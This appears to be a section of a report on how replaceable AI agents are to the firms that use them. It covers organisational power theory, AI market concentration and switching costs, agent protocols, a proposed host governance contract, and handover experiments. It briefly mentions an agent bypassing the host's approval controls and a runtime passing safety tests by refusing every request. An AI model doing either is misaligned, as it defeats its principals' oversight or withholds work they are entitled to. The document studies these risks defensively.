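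Centrality has two parts. Pervasiveness is how widely a department is connected to other departments, and immediacy is how quickly the organisation's main work would suffer if the department stopped. O'Byrne compares a finance department with a purchasing unit. The finance department deals with everyone through the budget, but a pause in budgeting may not stop production. The purchasing unit may have fewer connections, but losing it would have immediate and severe effects if stocks run out quickly. The manufacturer's purchasing agent is in much the same position.

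Hinings and colleagues published the test in 1974. They collected data from 28 departments in seven firms, all small breweries or packaging factories. Hickson explains that these firms suited the test because they had the same simple departmental structure, which made comparison easier. The researchers used questionnaires and interviews, so the substitutability scores rest on what people in the firms reported. They did not take any department out of service to see who could do its work.

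All four factors were related to power. O'Byrne reports that coping with uncertainty mattered most, followed by immediacy, difficulty of substitution (replaceability) and pervasiveness. A department that nobody else could run might still have little say if the firm could manage for six months without it. This supports measuring how soon a principal would feel an agent's absence, as well as how long a substitute would need to take over. The ranking comes from a small number of similar firms and may not hold for AI agents.

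Carol Saunders and Richard Scamell published a replication in 1982, which O'Byrne cites as evidence that the type of industry also affects the distribution of power. If so, departments that are equally hard to replace may have different amounts of influence in different industries. *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power* (Saunders, 1990) tested a modified version of the theory with 54 administrators at five universities. In this version, how much the other factors affect a department's power depends on how far the department controls the matters that others rely on. The results partially supported this version.

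Astley and Zajac (1990), in *Beyond Dyadic Exchange*, found that a department's power came from its place in the flow of work through the whole organisation, and argued against judging power by comparing how much two departments need each other. For the manufacturer, this would mean looking beyond its dealings with the provider to everything that depends on an order, including production, deliveries and payments. Two firms could pay the same fee for the same agent but depend on it to very different degrees.

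Ran Lachman's 1989 study questioned the direction of cause and effect. Lachman took the measurements at two points over two years. As O'Byrne describes it, the factors were related to power both times. But after Lachman allowed for how powerful each department had been at the start, changes in the factors did not predict its later power. The best predictor was its earlier power. Lachman suggested that being hard to replace might be a sign of power rather than a source of it.

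Crozier's maintenance men fit that suggestion, since they used their power to keep anyone else from learning the job. A provider with a strong hold on its customers could likewise refuse to let them export an agent's memory. If replaceability were only a sign of power, it would still be a useful measure, but a manufacturer that signed up a second provider could not assume that the first one's hold would weaken at once. O'Byrne suggests that people in an organisation may take time to recognise that conditions have changed, which could explain such a delay.

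In *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power*, Clegg rejected the whole approach, arguing that the theory explains how much influence managers have but takes for granted the wider power relations around them. Those relations mattered in Crozier's factories, where the maintenance men had rare skills but also the same job protection as civil servants, and the director could not hire mechanics from outside. Under different rules, the same skills would have given them less power. Any measurement of an AI agent's replaceability likewise depends on arrangements that somebody chose, such as who may cancel the contract and, as Hart and Moore emphasised, who keeps the assets afterwards.

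### Weber's objection

In *Economy and Society*, published in 1922 after his death, Max Weber questioned whether modern officials gain power because the state cannot do without them. He argued that if indispensability were decisive, slaves should have held power wherever free people shunned work, since slaves were at least as indispensable as officials.

Emerson's theory offers a partial answer. Owners depended on slaves' labour, but slaves depended on their owners for food, safety from punishment and often their lives. An owner could also usually buy another slave, so owners depended on slaves as a group, and the law and armed force made it very dangerous for the group to act together. This answer concedes much of Weber's point, because one side's need for the other then does not show who has more power. Jaquette makes a related criticism in the lecture slides *Resource Dependence Theory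 Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, that treating power only as a relation between two parties ignores the power bound up with oppressed social categories.

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik's *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) added a condition that helps explain the difference. As Jaquette summarises it, an organisation depends heavily on an outside supplier if the resource matters to the organisation's survival, there are few alternatives, and the supplier can decide who gets it. Every organisation needs electricity, but an electricity company cannot simply refuse to sell it. O'Byrne makes the same point about departments, which gain power from a resource only if they can choose whether to provide it.

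Being able to stop work gives a party power only if it can withstand the response. Slaves could rarely do this, but the French maintenance men could. The party must also want something and make its cooperation depend on getting it. If the work takes many people, they have to act together.

An AI provider often meets all of these conditions. It can suspend an account, raise its price or withdraw a model, within the limits of the contract and the law. It may lose little if one customer leaves, and its managers can say exactly what they want in return for continued service. A duty to supply, like the electricity company's, would remove some of that discretion even if the customer gained no alternatives.

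The agent itself may refuse a task, such as falsifying an invoice, but refusing gives it leverage only if it demands a concession in return for future work. It has no job protection, and the provider can alter it or switch it off. An agent could therefore be indispensable to the manufacturer and still have no bargaining power, much as Weber argued.

The manufacturer would still lack authority, because the agent's poor choices would stand even though nobody had threatened anything. The maintenance men's position let them get things they wanted, whereas an agent's position may only let its faults persist. The studies of workers are therefore better evidence about the provider's power than about the agent's, and they provide little evidence about dependence on a party that makes no demands.

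### The dismissal of the air traffic controllers

One of the largest tests of whether an employer could replace a skilled workforce came in the United States in 1981. Nearly 13,000 federal air traffic controllers went on strike on 3 August over pay, hours and working conditions. Federal law forbade them to strike. President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return, then dismissed more than 11,000 who did not, roughly 70% of the workforce.

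Supervisors, several hundred military controllers and the controllers who had stayed at work took over. The Federal Aviation Administration, which ran the system, had prepared a plan for a strike. It first told airlines to cut peak-time flights at the busiest airports by as much as half. About three-quarters of scheduled flights were soon operating, but traffic restrictions lasted into 1983. The agency had said it would rebuild its staff within two years, but it took closer to ten.

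The controllers should have been in a strong position by most measures of replaceability, because their work was essential, a stoppage had immediate effects, and new recruits needed years of training. The government could still dismiss them because it was willing to accept a worse service for a long time and had the legal right to impose one. In Emerson's terms, it found another source of labour and reduced the amount of work it needed done by keeping aircraft on the ground. A manufacturer could do something similar by making fewer products for a month while its staff placed the most urgent orders by hand.

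The episode also shows how one dismissal can make later threats more believable. In *Collision Course* (2011), a history of the strike, Joseph McCartin argued that it encouraged private employers to replace their own striking workers. Other employees could see that an employer might accept large losses rather than give in. If a large customer publicly dropped an AI provider at real expense, other providers might conclude that their own customers could do the same.

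The comparison with AI agents is limited because the aviation agency had to train each new controller, while a provider with enough computing capacity can start thousands of copies of a working agent. A shortage of skill is therefore less likely to delay a replacement agent than missing permissions, records or knowledge of the firm. Recovery could take days or weeks, whereas replacing the controllers took years. People who replace an agent would still need training, as the new controllers did, and the staff who supervise the agent may have lost their own skills by relying on it.

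Copying also removes a protection that the government had in 1981. The controllers' union had to persuade thousands of people to risk their jobs, and some of them refused or went back to work. A provider can stop all of its AI agents at once by withdrawing a model that runs only on its own computers, which leaves its customers with no working copies. A principal that wants the equivalent of the controllers who stayed needs another provider's agent, a model it can run itself or trained staff, and it has to arrange this before the dispute begins.

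## Market and usage data on switching costs and provider concentration

Many firms already pay a second AI provider, which is a first step towards having a second agent. According to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026), 52% of the businesses that use Anthropic or OpenAI use both. Ramp sells corporate cards and expense software, so it can see which AI companies its customers pay. It describes switching costs in this market as low, which may be true of the subscription, but a firm that wants to replace an agent also has to move the agent's work.

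### What a customer has to move

For the manufacturer whose AI agent buys its parts, the cost of changing agents has five main parts.

| Part of the cost | Example |
|---|---|
| Chat history and memory | The old agent's notes show that one supplier always delivers a week late, and the new agent starts without them |
| Tool integrations and permissions | Staff must connect the new agent to the stock system and the suppliers' sites, and set its spending limits again |
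| Prompts tuned to one model | A strict warning against splitting orders, written to correct the old model, makes the new one refuse splits that the factory needs |
| Evaluation and recertification | The firm repeats its tests, and its auditors review the new agent before it may spend money |
| Staff habits | Buyers know which of the old agent's orders to double-check, but the new agent makes its mistakes elsewhere |

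In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026) lists switching costs that include credentials, prompt libraries and test suites built around one model's behaviour. He adds that banks, healthcare providers and public bodies need documented data handling and a supplier they can hold liable. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman et al., 2025) makes the more general point that an application built around one model's quirks can be costly to move to another.

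A provider's memory of past interactions can also put a customer at a disadvantage before the customer leaves. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) describes a user who contests a decision such as a denied loan. The provider can cite years of archived conversations, while the user has no comparable record. A manufacturer complaining about its agent's past choices would have the same problem if only the provider kept the log.

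None of these works estimates the price of each part of the switching cost. Taboga infers that the total is large from what customers pay to stay with their current providers, citing a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access hundreds of models through one connection. Between May and September 2025, closed models, whose developers control all access to them, handled about 80% of the tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) on OpenRouter. Closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens on average, against $0.23 for open models that achieved about 90% of their performance. But the premium also pays for reliability and better performance, so it doesn't measure the switching cost alone.

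### How often customers change models

On OpenRouter, a developer can change models by editing one line of text. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked 358 model versions there from February 2024 to October 2026. After its first few weeks on sale, a typical version that had launched near the top in capability lost half its revenue share within 12 weeks and 96% within a year. Newer versions from rival companies took about four-fifths of the lost share. The half-life of revenue share was nine weeks in programming and seven months in role-play.

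Each version lost share within the applications that used it, so the loss did not come only from new applications replacing old ones. But much of the lost share may have been new work that went to newer models while existing work stayed where it was. Revenue on the marketplace grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, and the median frontier version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less than before.

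OpenRouter's customers are also unusually likely to switch models, since many of them chose it so they could. Zhang and colleagues describe their results as the rates at which a model loses value among buyers who can switch. They expect large companies with tested and integrated systems to switch more slowly.

Users who change models often stay with the same provider. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, looked at model use in the 20 days before and after major releases. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost little. Google's release of Gemini 2.0 Flash earlier that month seems to have added use without displacing other models. These short windows miss the slower losses to rivals that Zhang and colleagues found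 over a full year. Three of the four researchers on the Demirer study are affiliated with Microsoft or Amazon, which both sell access to models.

### Using several models at once

Demirer and colleagues also studied records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, whose customers probably include more established companies. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most firms using several models still relied on one for over 90% of their use, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of experimentation. OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used on Azure at the time, so many firms using two models there may have relied on only one developer.

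Ramp's payment records distinguish between providers. In *Anthropic's breakout month*, Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, found that 16% of businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, twice the share of a year earlier. Kharazian suggests that engineers and sales staff may prefer different products, or that firms may be trying out a second vendor before settling on one. In the first case, a firm could have two agents and no substitute for either, because the sales team's agent has never had access to the engineers' systems.

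Ramp also reported in May 2026 that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor. Many firms pay both Anthropic and OpenAI, so "switched" can't always mean that they left the old vendor. Anthropic's share of businesses quadrupled over the preceding year while OpenAI's rose by 0.3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*. Unless OpenAI replaced many lost customers with new ones, most of Anthropic's gains came from firms that kept OpenAI or had never used it.

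### How customers respond to price

Estimates of price sensitivity differ because they compare different things. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens processed through OpenRouter, compared all the models available there and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use. OpenRouter takes a fee on customer spending, so it has an interest in showing that customers need many models. The comparison also mixes the effects of price and quality, since better models tend to cost more.

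After controlling for measured capability and some other features, Zhang and colleagues found that a 10% lower price was associated with about 7% more use for the median version. Demirer and colleagues compared companies hosting the same open model on the same day, where quality differs least, and found about 11% more use for a 10% lower price. OpenRouter's software chooses the host for some customers, partly based on price, so not all of that response reflects customers' own decisions.

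Capability had a much stronger effect than price. In Zhang and colleagues' estimates, an advantage of one standard deviation in measured capability multiplied a version's share by about 15. A provider whose model falls behind can therefore expect to lose business quickly, while one that raises its price by a tenth may lose little. A principal's threat to leave probably deters some kinds of bad service much better than others. For example, if a purchasing agent favors an expensive supplier, that might not affect its model's score on any benchmark that customers use to choose a model.

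### Provider shares and the concentration index

The most recent payment figures come from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. In August 2026, 43.8% of US businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic and 39.8% paid OpenAI. Businesses that paid both count toward both percentages, so these are not market shares, and they don't measure how much each business used either provider.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a standard measure of concentration, is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share, and it requires shares that add up to 100 percent. A monopoly scores 10,000, four equal companies score 2,500, and a market of many tiny companies scores close to zero. Squaring gives large companies more weight, so a market with one dominant supplier scores higher than a market with the same number of suppliers of equal size.

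The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, published enterprise LLM market shares for late 2025. Aigazine's *Anthropic captures 40% of enterprise LLM market* reports the shares of the four largest providers, and The Pulse by 42neurons' *Enterprise LLM API market share by usage (leading providers)* lists the remaining 4% as split among Cohere, Mistral, Qwen, DeepSeek and others.

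| Provider | Share of companies' use | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 1,600 |
| OpenAI | 27% | 729 |
| Google | 21% | 441 |
| Meta | 8% | 64 |
| All others | 4% | 16 at most |
| Total | 100% | 2,834 to 2,850 |

The result is what a market of about three and a half equal-sized companies would produce. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. Menlo Ventures' *Mid Year LLM Report 2025* (2025) had put Anthropic at 32%, OpenAI at 25%, Google at 20%, Meta at 9% and DeepSeek at 1%. Those shares give an index between 2,131 and 2,300, depending on how the other 13% was divided. On Menlo's figures, concentration rose in the second half of 2025.

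*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by the venture capital firm a16z, instead put OpenAI first, with about 56% of large companies' spending on models. Both Menlo and a16z have invested in the company that their own survey ranked first. Menlo's mid-year shares measured use, while a16z's measured spending. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports that a16z questioned 100 chief information officers, who expected the 2026 shares to be 53% for OpenAI and 18% each for Anthropic and Google. Those three shares alone would give an index of 3,457. Despite their differences, both surveys describe a market with few large suppliers.

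A concentration index for the whole market can make a principal seem to have more alternatives than it does. Demirer and colleagues calculated separate figures for different uses on OpenRouter in 2025. Many uses, including programming, health and marketing, scored between 3,000 and 5,000, and translation scored nearly 8,000. The index for all uses together was much lower. The manufacturer needs to know how many providers offer an agent that can buy parts, and a provider doesn't count toward that number just because its models are popular for role-play.

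### Shared clouds and chips

Two model providers are only partly independent if they run on the same computers. Demirer and colleagues found that Microsoft, Google and Amazon all host Anthropic's models, and that Microsoft also hosts OpenAI's. If a firm divided its work equally between Claude and GPT models and bought both through Azure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman concentration index for its own purchases would be 5,000 for models and 10,000 for hosting.

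Buying directly from each developer may not avoid dependence on the major clouds, since Demirer and colleagues think Anthropic's and OpenAI's own services probably run on them too. Hopkins and colleagues write that nearly all AI deployments depend on infrastructure companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

Suppose that each of two model providers is down 1% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both will be down at the same time for less than an hour a year. If half of each provider's downtime comes from a cloud they share, both will be down at the same time for about 44 hours a year. To judge a backup, the manufacturer therefore needs to know where each provider runs its models as well as who the providers are.

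AI providers also share a dependence on chips. Taboga describes Nvidia as the primary supplier of AI processors. If Nvidia stopped deliveries, existing processors would keep running, so customers would feel the effects more slowly than in a cloud failure. A more likely problem is that a substitute provider would lack the capacity for new customers. If a large provider failed, its customers might all apply to the same few rivals at once. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, demand exceeded its computing capacity within days, and it temporarily stopped accepting new subscriptions.

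Taboga notes that Anthropic and OpenAI also share an investor, Amazon. A dispute with Amazon could affect both companies, though having a common investor doesn't mean they would fail together.

### Whether agents will make leaving harder or easier

*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that switching can become harder even as models become cheaper. As token prices fall, providers can earn more from the interfaces and accumulated records around the model. The Model Context Protocol makes it easier to connect agents to tools, but products that use it may still handle logins and model choice in their own way. Prompt caching, where a provider charges less for text it has recently processed, also gives customers a reason to keep a workflow with the same provider.

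Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, argues that vendors of ordinary business software are doing something similar by using AI to personalise their products and build them more deeply into customers' work, making them harder to leave. Both works use economic theory, and neither measures how much switching costs have risen.

Some expect agents to do most of the work of switching models. Kharazian, in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, wrote that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, did the same tasks more cheaply and that the cost of switching between models was minimal. A coding agent can write new connections to tools, convert old records and revise prompts until the new model passes the old tests. Klotz reports that small teams with such agents can build working applications in days or weeks, work that once took large teams months. Taboga cites a report that the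 startup Lindy switched all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

Klotz's own analysis gives a reason to doubt that cheap programming makes the whole switch inexpensive. By a common estimate, running and maintaining software accounts for 60–80% of its lifetime cost, so cheaper development reduces only the smaller part. Changing agents also involves work that no coding agent can do alone, such as exporting memory that the old provider refuses to release or approving its own access to the company's bank account.

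In the original purchasing agent example, the manufacturer faced one-off costs of 600,000 and a six-month transition, and leaving was worthwhile only if the agent did more than 70,000 of harm a month. If coding agents cut the one-off costs by 80% but audits and retraining still took six months, this tolerance threshold would fall to 50,000. If the transition also shrank to one month, it would fall to about 29,000. The prediction of cheap switching therefore depends heavily on whether agents can shorten testing and approval. That prediction is most plausible in programming, where automatic tests can check much of the work.

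A firm that uses agents to escape a software vendor may become more dependent on an AI provider. Klotz points out that the firm would own the resulting code but still rely on outside AI systems to develop and maintain it. The same problem could arise when a firm changes AI providers. If the incumbent has the only agent that can carry out the migration, the firm should complete the migration before giving notice.

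### Downloadable weights as an exit

Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. A customer with suitable computers can run the model on them, and other companies can host it. The customer can therefore change hosts without changing models, which is usually not possible with a closed model, and prompts tuned to the model should need little revision. The customer can also keep an old version for as long as it likes, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that developers stop serving a version after a median of 16 months.

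An open model may not have a second host available. In late 2025, Demirer and colleagues counted 14 open models on OpenRouter with at least ten hosts each and 137 with only one. Hosts of the same model also differed widely in speed and price. A principal that relies on an open model therefore needs to check that another host offers it with enough capacity, or that the principal's own computers can run it. Most firms don't have the equipment to run Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

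Published weights are only part of the service a customer needs. Taboga lists other parts, including the software that manages the model's work, its tools and sources of information, and guarantees about security and support. Running the model in-house also takes specialist staff and a way to test and monitor it. The manufacturer could therefore download a model and still not have a working purchasing agent. Any fault in the model's judgement would also remain, because every host serves the same weights.

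Open models may hold down prices even for customers who never use them. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* argues that their availability limits how much closed providers can charge for a given quality, because customers could leave if the price rose too far. The evidence so far is mixed. Ramp found that the average effective price its customers paid per token fell 41% from its March 2026 peak, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced price cuts. But customers had also moved to those companies' cheaper models, so the fall doesn't show how much open models contributed.

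App developers on OpenRouter have widely adopted open models, but most of Ramp's customers have not. Taboga estimates that closed models from the four leading US developers fell from 64% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026, although total use of those models grew nearly fortyfold. Among businesses in Ramp's data that spend money on AI, only 6.4% used open models, and Ramp thinks even that figure is probably too high.

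### Routine work and work that cannot stop

Usage data measure tokens, revenue or paying customers, but not how badly a firm would suffer if a task stopped. Suppose the manufacturer uses 95% of its tokens to draft emails and summarise documents, and changes models for that work every three months. The other 5% go to the purchasing agent, which it has never replaced. Its overall usage data would suggest that it switches models very readily, even though its production line depends on a single agent. To assess its authority over that agent, the manufacturer would need separate figures for purchasing.

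Rare switching is just as hard to interpret, because it can mean that customers are trapped or that they are satisfied. Zhang and colleagues found that frontier versions did not lose share in translation as they aged, and translation was the most concentrated use that Demirer and colleagues measured. Translation customers were using some of the least capable and cheapest models on the market, through a service that made changing easy, so the simpler explanation is that those models translated well enough.

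Customers' behaviour after they have a reason to leave is more informative. For example, Google raised the price of Gemini 2.5 Flash in July 2025, after many customers had adopted it at a promotional rate, and DeepSeek did the same with V4 Flash in August 2026. If existing customers stayed while new ones chose other models, that would point to switching costs. If both groups kept buying, the models may have been worth the higher price. A firm can gather similar evidence by recording each time its staff wanted to replace an agent, whether they did and, if not, what stopped them.

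## Whether a second agent can take over the first one's work

The manufacturer can pay a second AI provider for another agent, but that agent still has to connect to the stock system and the suppliers, and then handle the orders the old one left open. Shared protocols, which are published rules for how programs exchange messages, have made connecting much easier. Handling the open orders is harder, because the new agent may not know which ones a manager approved or which ones a supplier has already received.

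### The protocols and who maintains them

If the manufacturer's stock system supports the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting agents to tools and data, any agent that supports MCP can read the stock figures without custom code. In December 2025, Anthropic handed MCP over to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), which the Linux Foundation set up to look after shared software for AI agents.

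Agent2Agent (A2A) standardises how agents find each other and exchange work. An agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents use the card to send it tasks. A supplier's sales agent could therefore deal with the manufacturer's new purchasing agent much as it dealt with the old one. Google launched A2A in 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation now hosts A2A as well, according to its *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). Agent cards can carry a digital signature, which confirms who published the card but not how well the agent buys parts.

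The Agent Client Protocol connects coding agents to editors, the programs in which developers write software. A developer can change agents and keep the same editor. Zed and JetBrains, which both make editors, run the protocol jointly. Under the protocol's *Governance* rules, each company supplies one lead maintainer, who can veto other maintainers' decisions. The companies call this arrangement interim and plan to move the protocol to an independent foundation.

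Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that common protocols could give companies more freedom to choose providers on cost or performance. JetBrains (2025) advertised the Agent Client Protocol as having "No vendor lock-in". This fairly describes the link between agent and editor, but a customer can also be locked in by the information the old agent held and the work it left unfinished.

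### What a shared connection leaves out

Majid compared the public documentation of several agent products and found that "approved" means different things in each. In DeepSeek Harness, a runtime, approval is a one-time permission for one tool call. In OpenAI's Codex, it can cover a category of commands for the rest of a session. In Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, policy software can give approval with no person involved. If the manufacturer copied a field reading "approved" from one product to another, a manager's consent to one order could become standing permission for all similar orders.

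A new agent may also not know whether a request has already taken effect. If the connection fails after an agent sends an order, the agent gets no reply, but the supplier may still have received the order. DeepSeek Harness tells the model that the outcome is unknown and advises it against an unsafe retry. Majid considers this useful but not enough, because it works only if the next model follows the advice.

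Changing providers also changes who sees the firm's data. A new purchasing agent may need to read price lists and supplier contracts that the manufacturer promised to keep confidential. Majid argues that accepting a provider shouldn't automatically authorise sending it everything its predecessor saw. On this view, sending a confidential document to a cloud model needs permission even if the model never uses a tool.

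### The Host Governance Contract

Majid proposes a Host Governance Contract, which keeps these matters in five linked records held by the host, the principal's own system. The purchasing details below are illustrative.

| Record | What it contains | Purchasing example |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime binding | The runtime the host accepted, its version, and the operations it supports | The new agent may read stock figures and propose orders |
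| Governed run | Whose authority the work uses, and its limits | A purchasing officer may spend up to 50,000 per order |
| Action revision | The exact operation proposed | 4,000 bearings from one supplier, at one price, to one address |
| Decision | Who or what allowed the operation, under which policy, and until when | A manager approved that exact order, valid for two days |
| Execution record | What the host sent and what it knows about the result | The host sent the order and received no reply |

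The host identifies each attempt by an action key

*k* = (*r*, *a*, *v*)

where *r* is the run, *a* the action and *v* the revision. If the agent changes the delivery address, *v* changes, and the approval of the earlier revision no longer applies.

Each approved action comes with the right to send its order once. Just before sending the order, the host checks the authority again and permanently uses up that right. A crash between using up the right and sending the order can leave an order that looks sent but never went out. Majid accepts that some work will therefore stay unfinished until someone checks, because if the host sent the order before recording it, a crash could make a sent order look unsent, and the host might send it again.

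A key alone is not enough, as Majid shows with the example of a purchase whose reply is lost just before a change of runtime. The host has used up the right to send the purchase but has no record of the outcome, so it holds any action that might duplicate the purchase or depend on it.

The host stops the old runtime from starting new actions before it lets the new one begin. Suppose the new agent proposes the same purchase again, as order 18. A system that compared only identifiers would send the order, since nobody has used the right attached to it. The hold blocks order 18 until a query settles what happened to order 17. If the query finds order 17, the host marks order 18 as superseded. If the query proves that order 17 never arrived, the host can reassess order 18 and release it. The same hold would help a human buyer who took over from the agent, since without it the buyer would be just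 as likely to order the bearings twice.

The contract turns this procedure into eight obligations for the host:

1. Identify the participants and the work they may do.
2. Keep the ability to use a tool separate from permission to use it, and withhold any login that would let the runtime go around the host.
3. Check a person's standing authority separately from the approval of a particular action, and never count an automated review as human approval.
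4. Tie each approval to the exact content of the action.
5. Send at most one request for each action key.
6. Keep unknown outcomes visible and block actions that conflict with them.
7. Preserve a history that links each action to its approval and its result.
8. Distinguish between stopping new work, revoking authority, cancelling an action and replacing the runtime.

Majid also gives six conditions under which a replacement preserves the organisation's control. Operations must keep their meaning, and nobody's authority may silently widen. The host must still recognise approved revisions and used-up rights, and identify who made each decision and under which policy. An unknown outcome must remain unknown until there is evidence. Pending work, holds and the block on the old runtime must survive the change.

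A replacement could meet all six conditions and still be bad at buying parts. The contract therefore covers only part of what replaceability requires, and the manufacturer would need to test the new agent's competence separately.

### Assumptions, limits and tests

The contract's protection holds only if every action it covers passes through the host, nobody can alter or roll back the host's records unnoticed, and the record of a used-up right survives a crash. The manufacturer in the original example doesn't meet the first condition, because the supplier logins are in the agent's account and the agent can order without going through any host. A coding agent with broad access to a developer's computer may also be able to bypass the host.

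Even if all three assumptions hold, sending a request once does not guarantee a single delivery. A supplier's system might process the same request twice, or two unrelated runs might order the same parts. Holds can also cause delays. By default, a hold covers every governed action in the same run, so one lost reply could delay unrelated purchases. An authorised person can make exceptions, but the managers of a factory with four days of stock need to know how long that takes.

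Majid proposes 13 tests of whether a host meets its obligations. In one, a result is lost, the runtime is replaced, and equivalent work is proposed under a new key. The host passes only if the hold remains. Another checks that a new runtime can continue authorised work after a handover. This second test matters because a runtime could satisfy many of the safety rules by refusing every request. Testers must also check what reached the supplier, since an agent's report could be wrong.

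Majid's safety arguments are outlines of proofs. The design has not been implemented, so there is no evidence yet of how much delay the holds would cause or how often ordinary products fail the tests.

### Taking over unfinished tasks

Experiments on handovers have measured how well a new model continues another's work, mostly in programming. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted a Qwen model while it was fixing bugs in real software projects. They stopped the work at 181 points across 75 tasks, for example after the first change to the code or the first test result. Another copy of Qwen, a Gemma model or a Devstral model then took over. Some successors received only the current files, some also received the full log of earlier work, and others received notes.

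| Successor | Solved with files only | Solved with full log | Median steps, files only | Median steps, full log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4% | 52.5% | 99 | 41 |
| Gemma | 42.5% | 49.2% | 49 | 21 |
| Devstral | 34.3% | 49.2% | 175 | 73 |

The log saved each successor more than half the steps. It also cut Devstral's disadvantage against Qwen from 12 percentage points to about three, so good records can make a weaker substitute much more usable. Taking over without records required the most effort when the first agent had already tried a repair after a failed test, because a successor with only the files could not tell what had failed or why the code had changed.

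The solved rates make takeovers look more successful than they were. At 61 of the 181 points, the first agent had already fixed the fault, and its successor only had to avoid breaking anything. Where work remained, successors with only the files completed 14–24% of the tasks, and the best form of record raised this to 24–28%. KC and Budathoki used fairly small models, so the strongest current models would probably finish more. The benefit of the log probably generalizes better than the solved rates do.

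Timing also affects the result. *AgentBaton* (2026) studied handovers from a stronger model to a smaller one. In one case, Qwen 3.8 27B failed when it took over from GPT-5.6 Sol 45% of the way through the run but succeeded when it took over at 60%. Handovers tended to work once there was a usable draft, some feedback from testing it, and a narrower problem left to solve. A manufacturer planning a replacement can wait for such a moment, but it may not have that choice if its provider suddenly withdraws the agent.

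*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of models on work closer to purchasing. GPT-5 began 739 invented tasks, many involving an order service, and six other models continued them. When given an organised summary of the facts, decisions and completed actions, the successors met 79–93% of the individual requirements. But they met every requirement in only 37–52% of tasks, with Kimi K2 lowest and GPT-5.4 highest.

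Access to the complete history raised GPT-5.4's rate from 52% to 58%. Giving it the correct current state of the task instead raised the rate to 85%. That condition supplied part of the answer, so it overstates what a real handover could achieve. The result still suggests that much of the difficulty lies in working out the current state from the history, which is a reason for the host to keep a current record of each order as well as a log.

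Li and colleagues examined 19 tasks in which the summary clearly stated that the first agent had already updated a delivery address. Across the six models, the successor repeated the update in two of 114 continuations. Both repeats happened on the same task, so they don't give a reliable error rate, but they support Majid's view that a written warning is a weaker safeguard than a host that blocks the request.

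These task results don't isolate the effect of changing models, since a model may also fail at work it began itself. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) measured that effect by having one model hold a conversation and another write the final reply. Each result was compared with the second model's performance when it had written the whole conversation. On a test of following instructions that built up over three turns, the effect ranged from a loss of 8 percentage points to a gain of 13. GPT-5 nano did much better after taking over from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse after taking over from GPT-5 nano.

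On a second test, the models answered questions about a passage that stayed in view throughout. The new model sometimes kept to its predecessor's answers instead of rechecking the passage. This matters when a principal dismisses an agent for poor judgement. If the old purchasing agent repeatedly described an expensive supplier as the best choice in its log, its successor may accept that description even if it would have chosen differently without the log. The shared-fault fraction could then be higher in use than in a test where the substitute sees only the past orders. The manufacturer should test the substitute both with and without the records it would inherit.

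### Moving memory and prompts

An agent's memory can lose information before another model takes over. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had a small Llama model and a small Qwen model write notes on the same 48 invented histories, then answer questions from their own notes and from each other's. Qwen's accuracy fell from 47% with its own notes to 34% with Llama's, while Llama's rose from 38% to 48% with Qwen's. These changes were mainly due to information missing from the notes. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes had kept 86% of the evidence needed for the answers, compared with 65% for Llama's.

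When the models instead stored facts in a fixed form, such as a project, the word "deadline" and a date, changing the model that wrote them made almost no difference. However, Goyal and Ray had designed the form to fit the questions. A purchasing database could use a similar form for delivery times and prices, but it might have no field for the reason a buyer distrusts a supplier.

They also tried to repair inherited notes. When the repairing model had only the notes, it never reached 90% of the performance it could achieve with its own notes. With the original histories, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases, at a median cost of about $0.76. Llama never did, because it ran out of space for its output. A memory format that other runtimes can read is therefore not enough if the old agent left out something important. The manufacturer also needs to keep the original messages and order records,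 as far as privacy rules allow.

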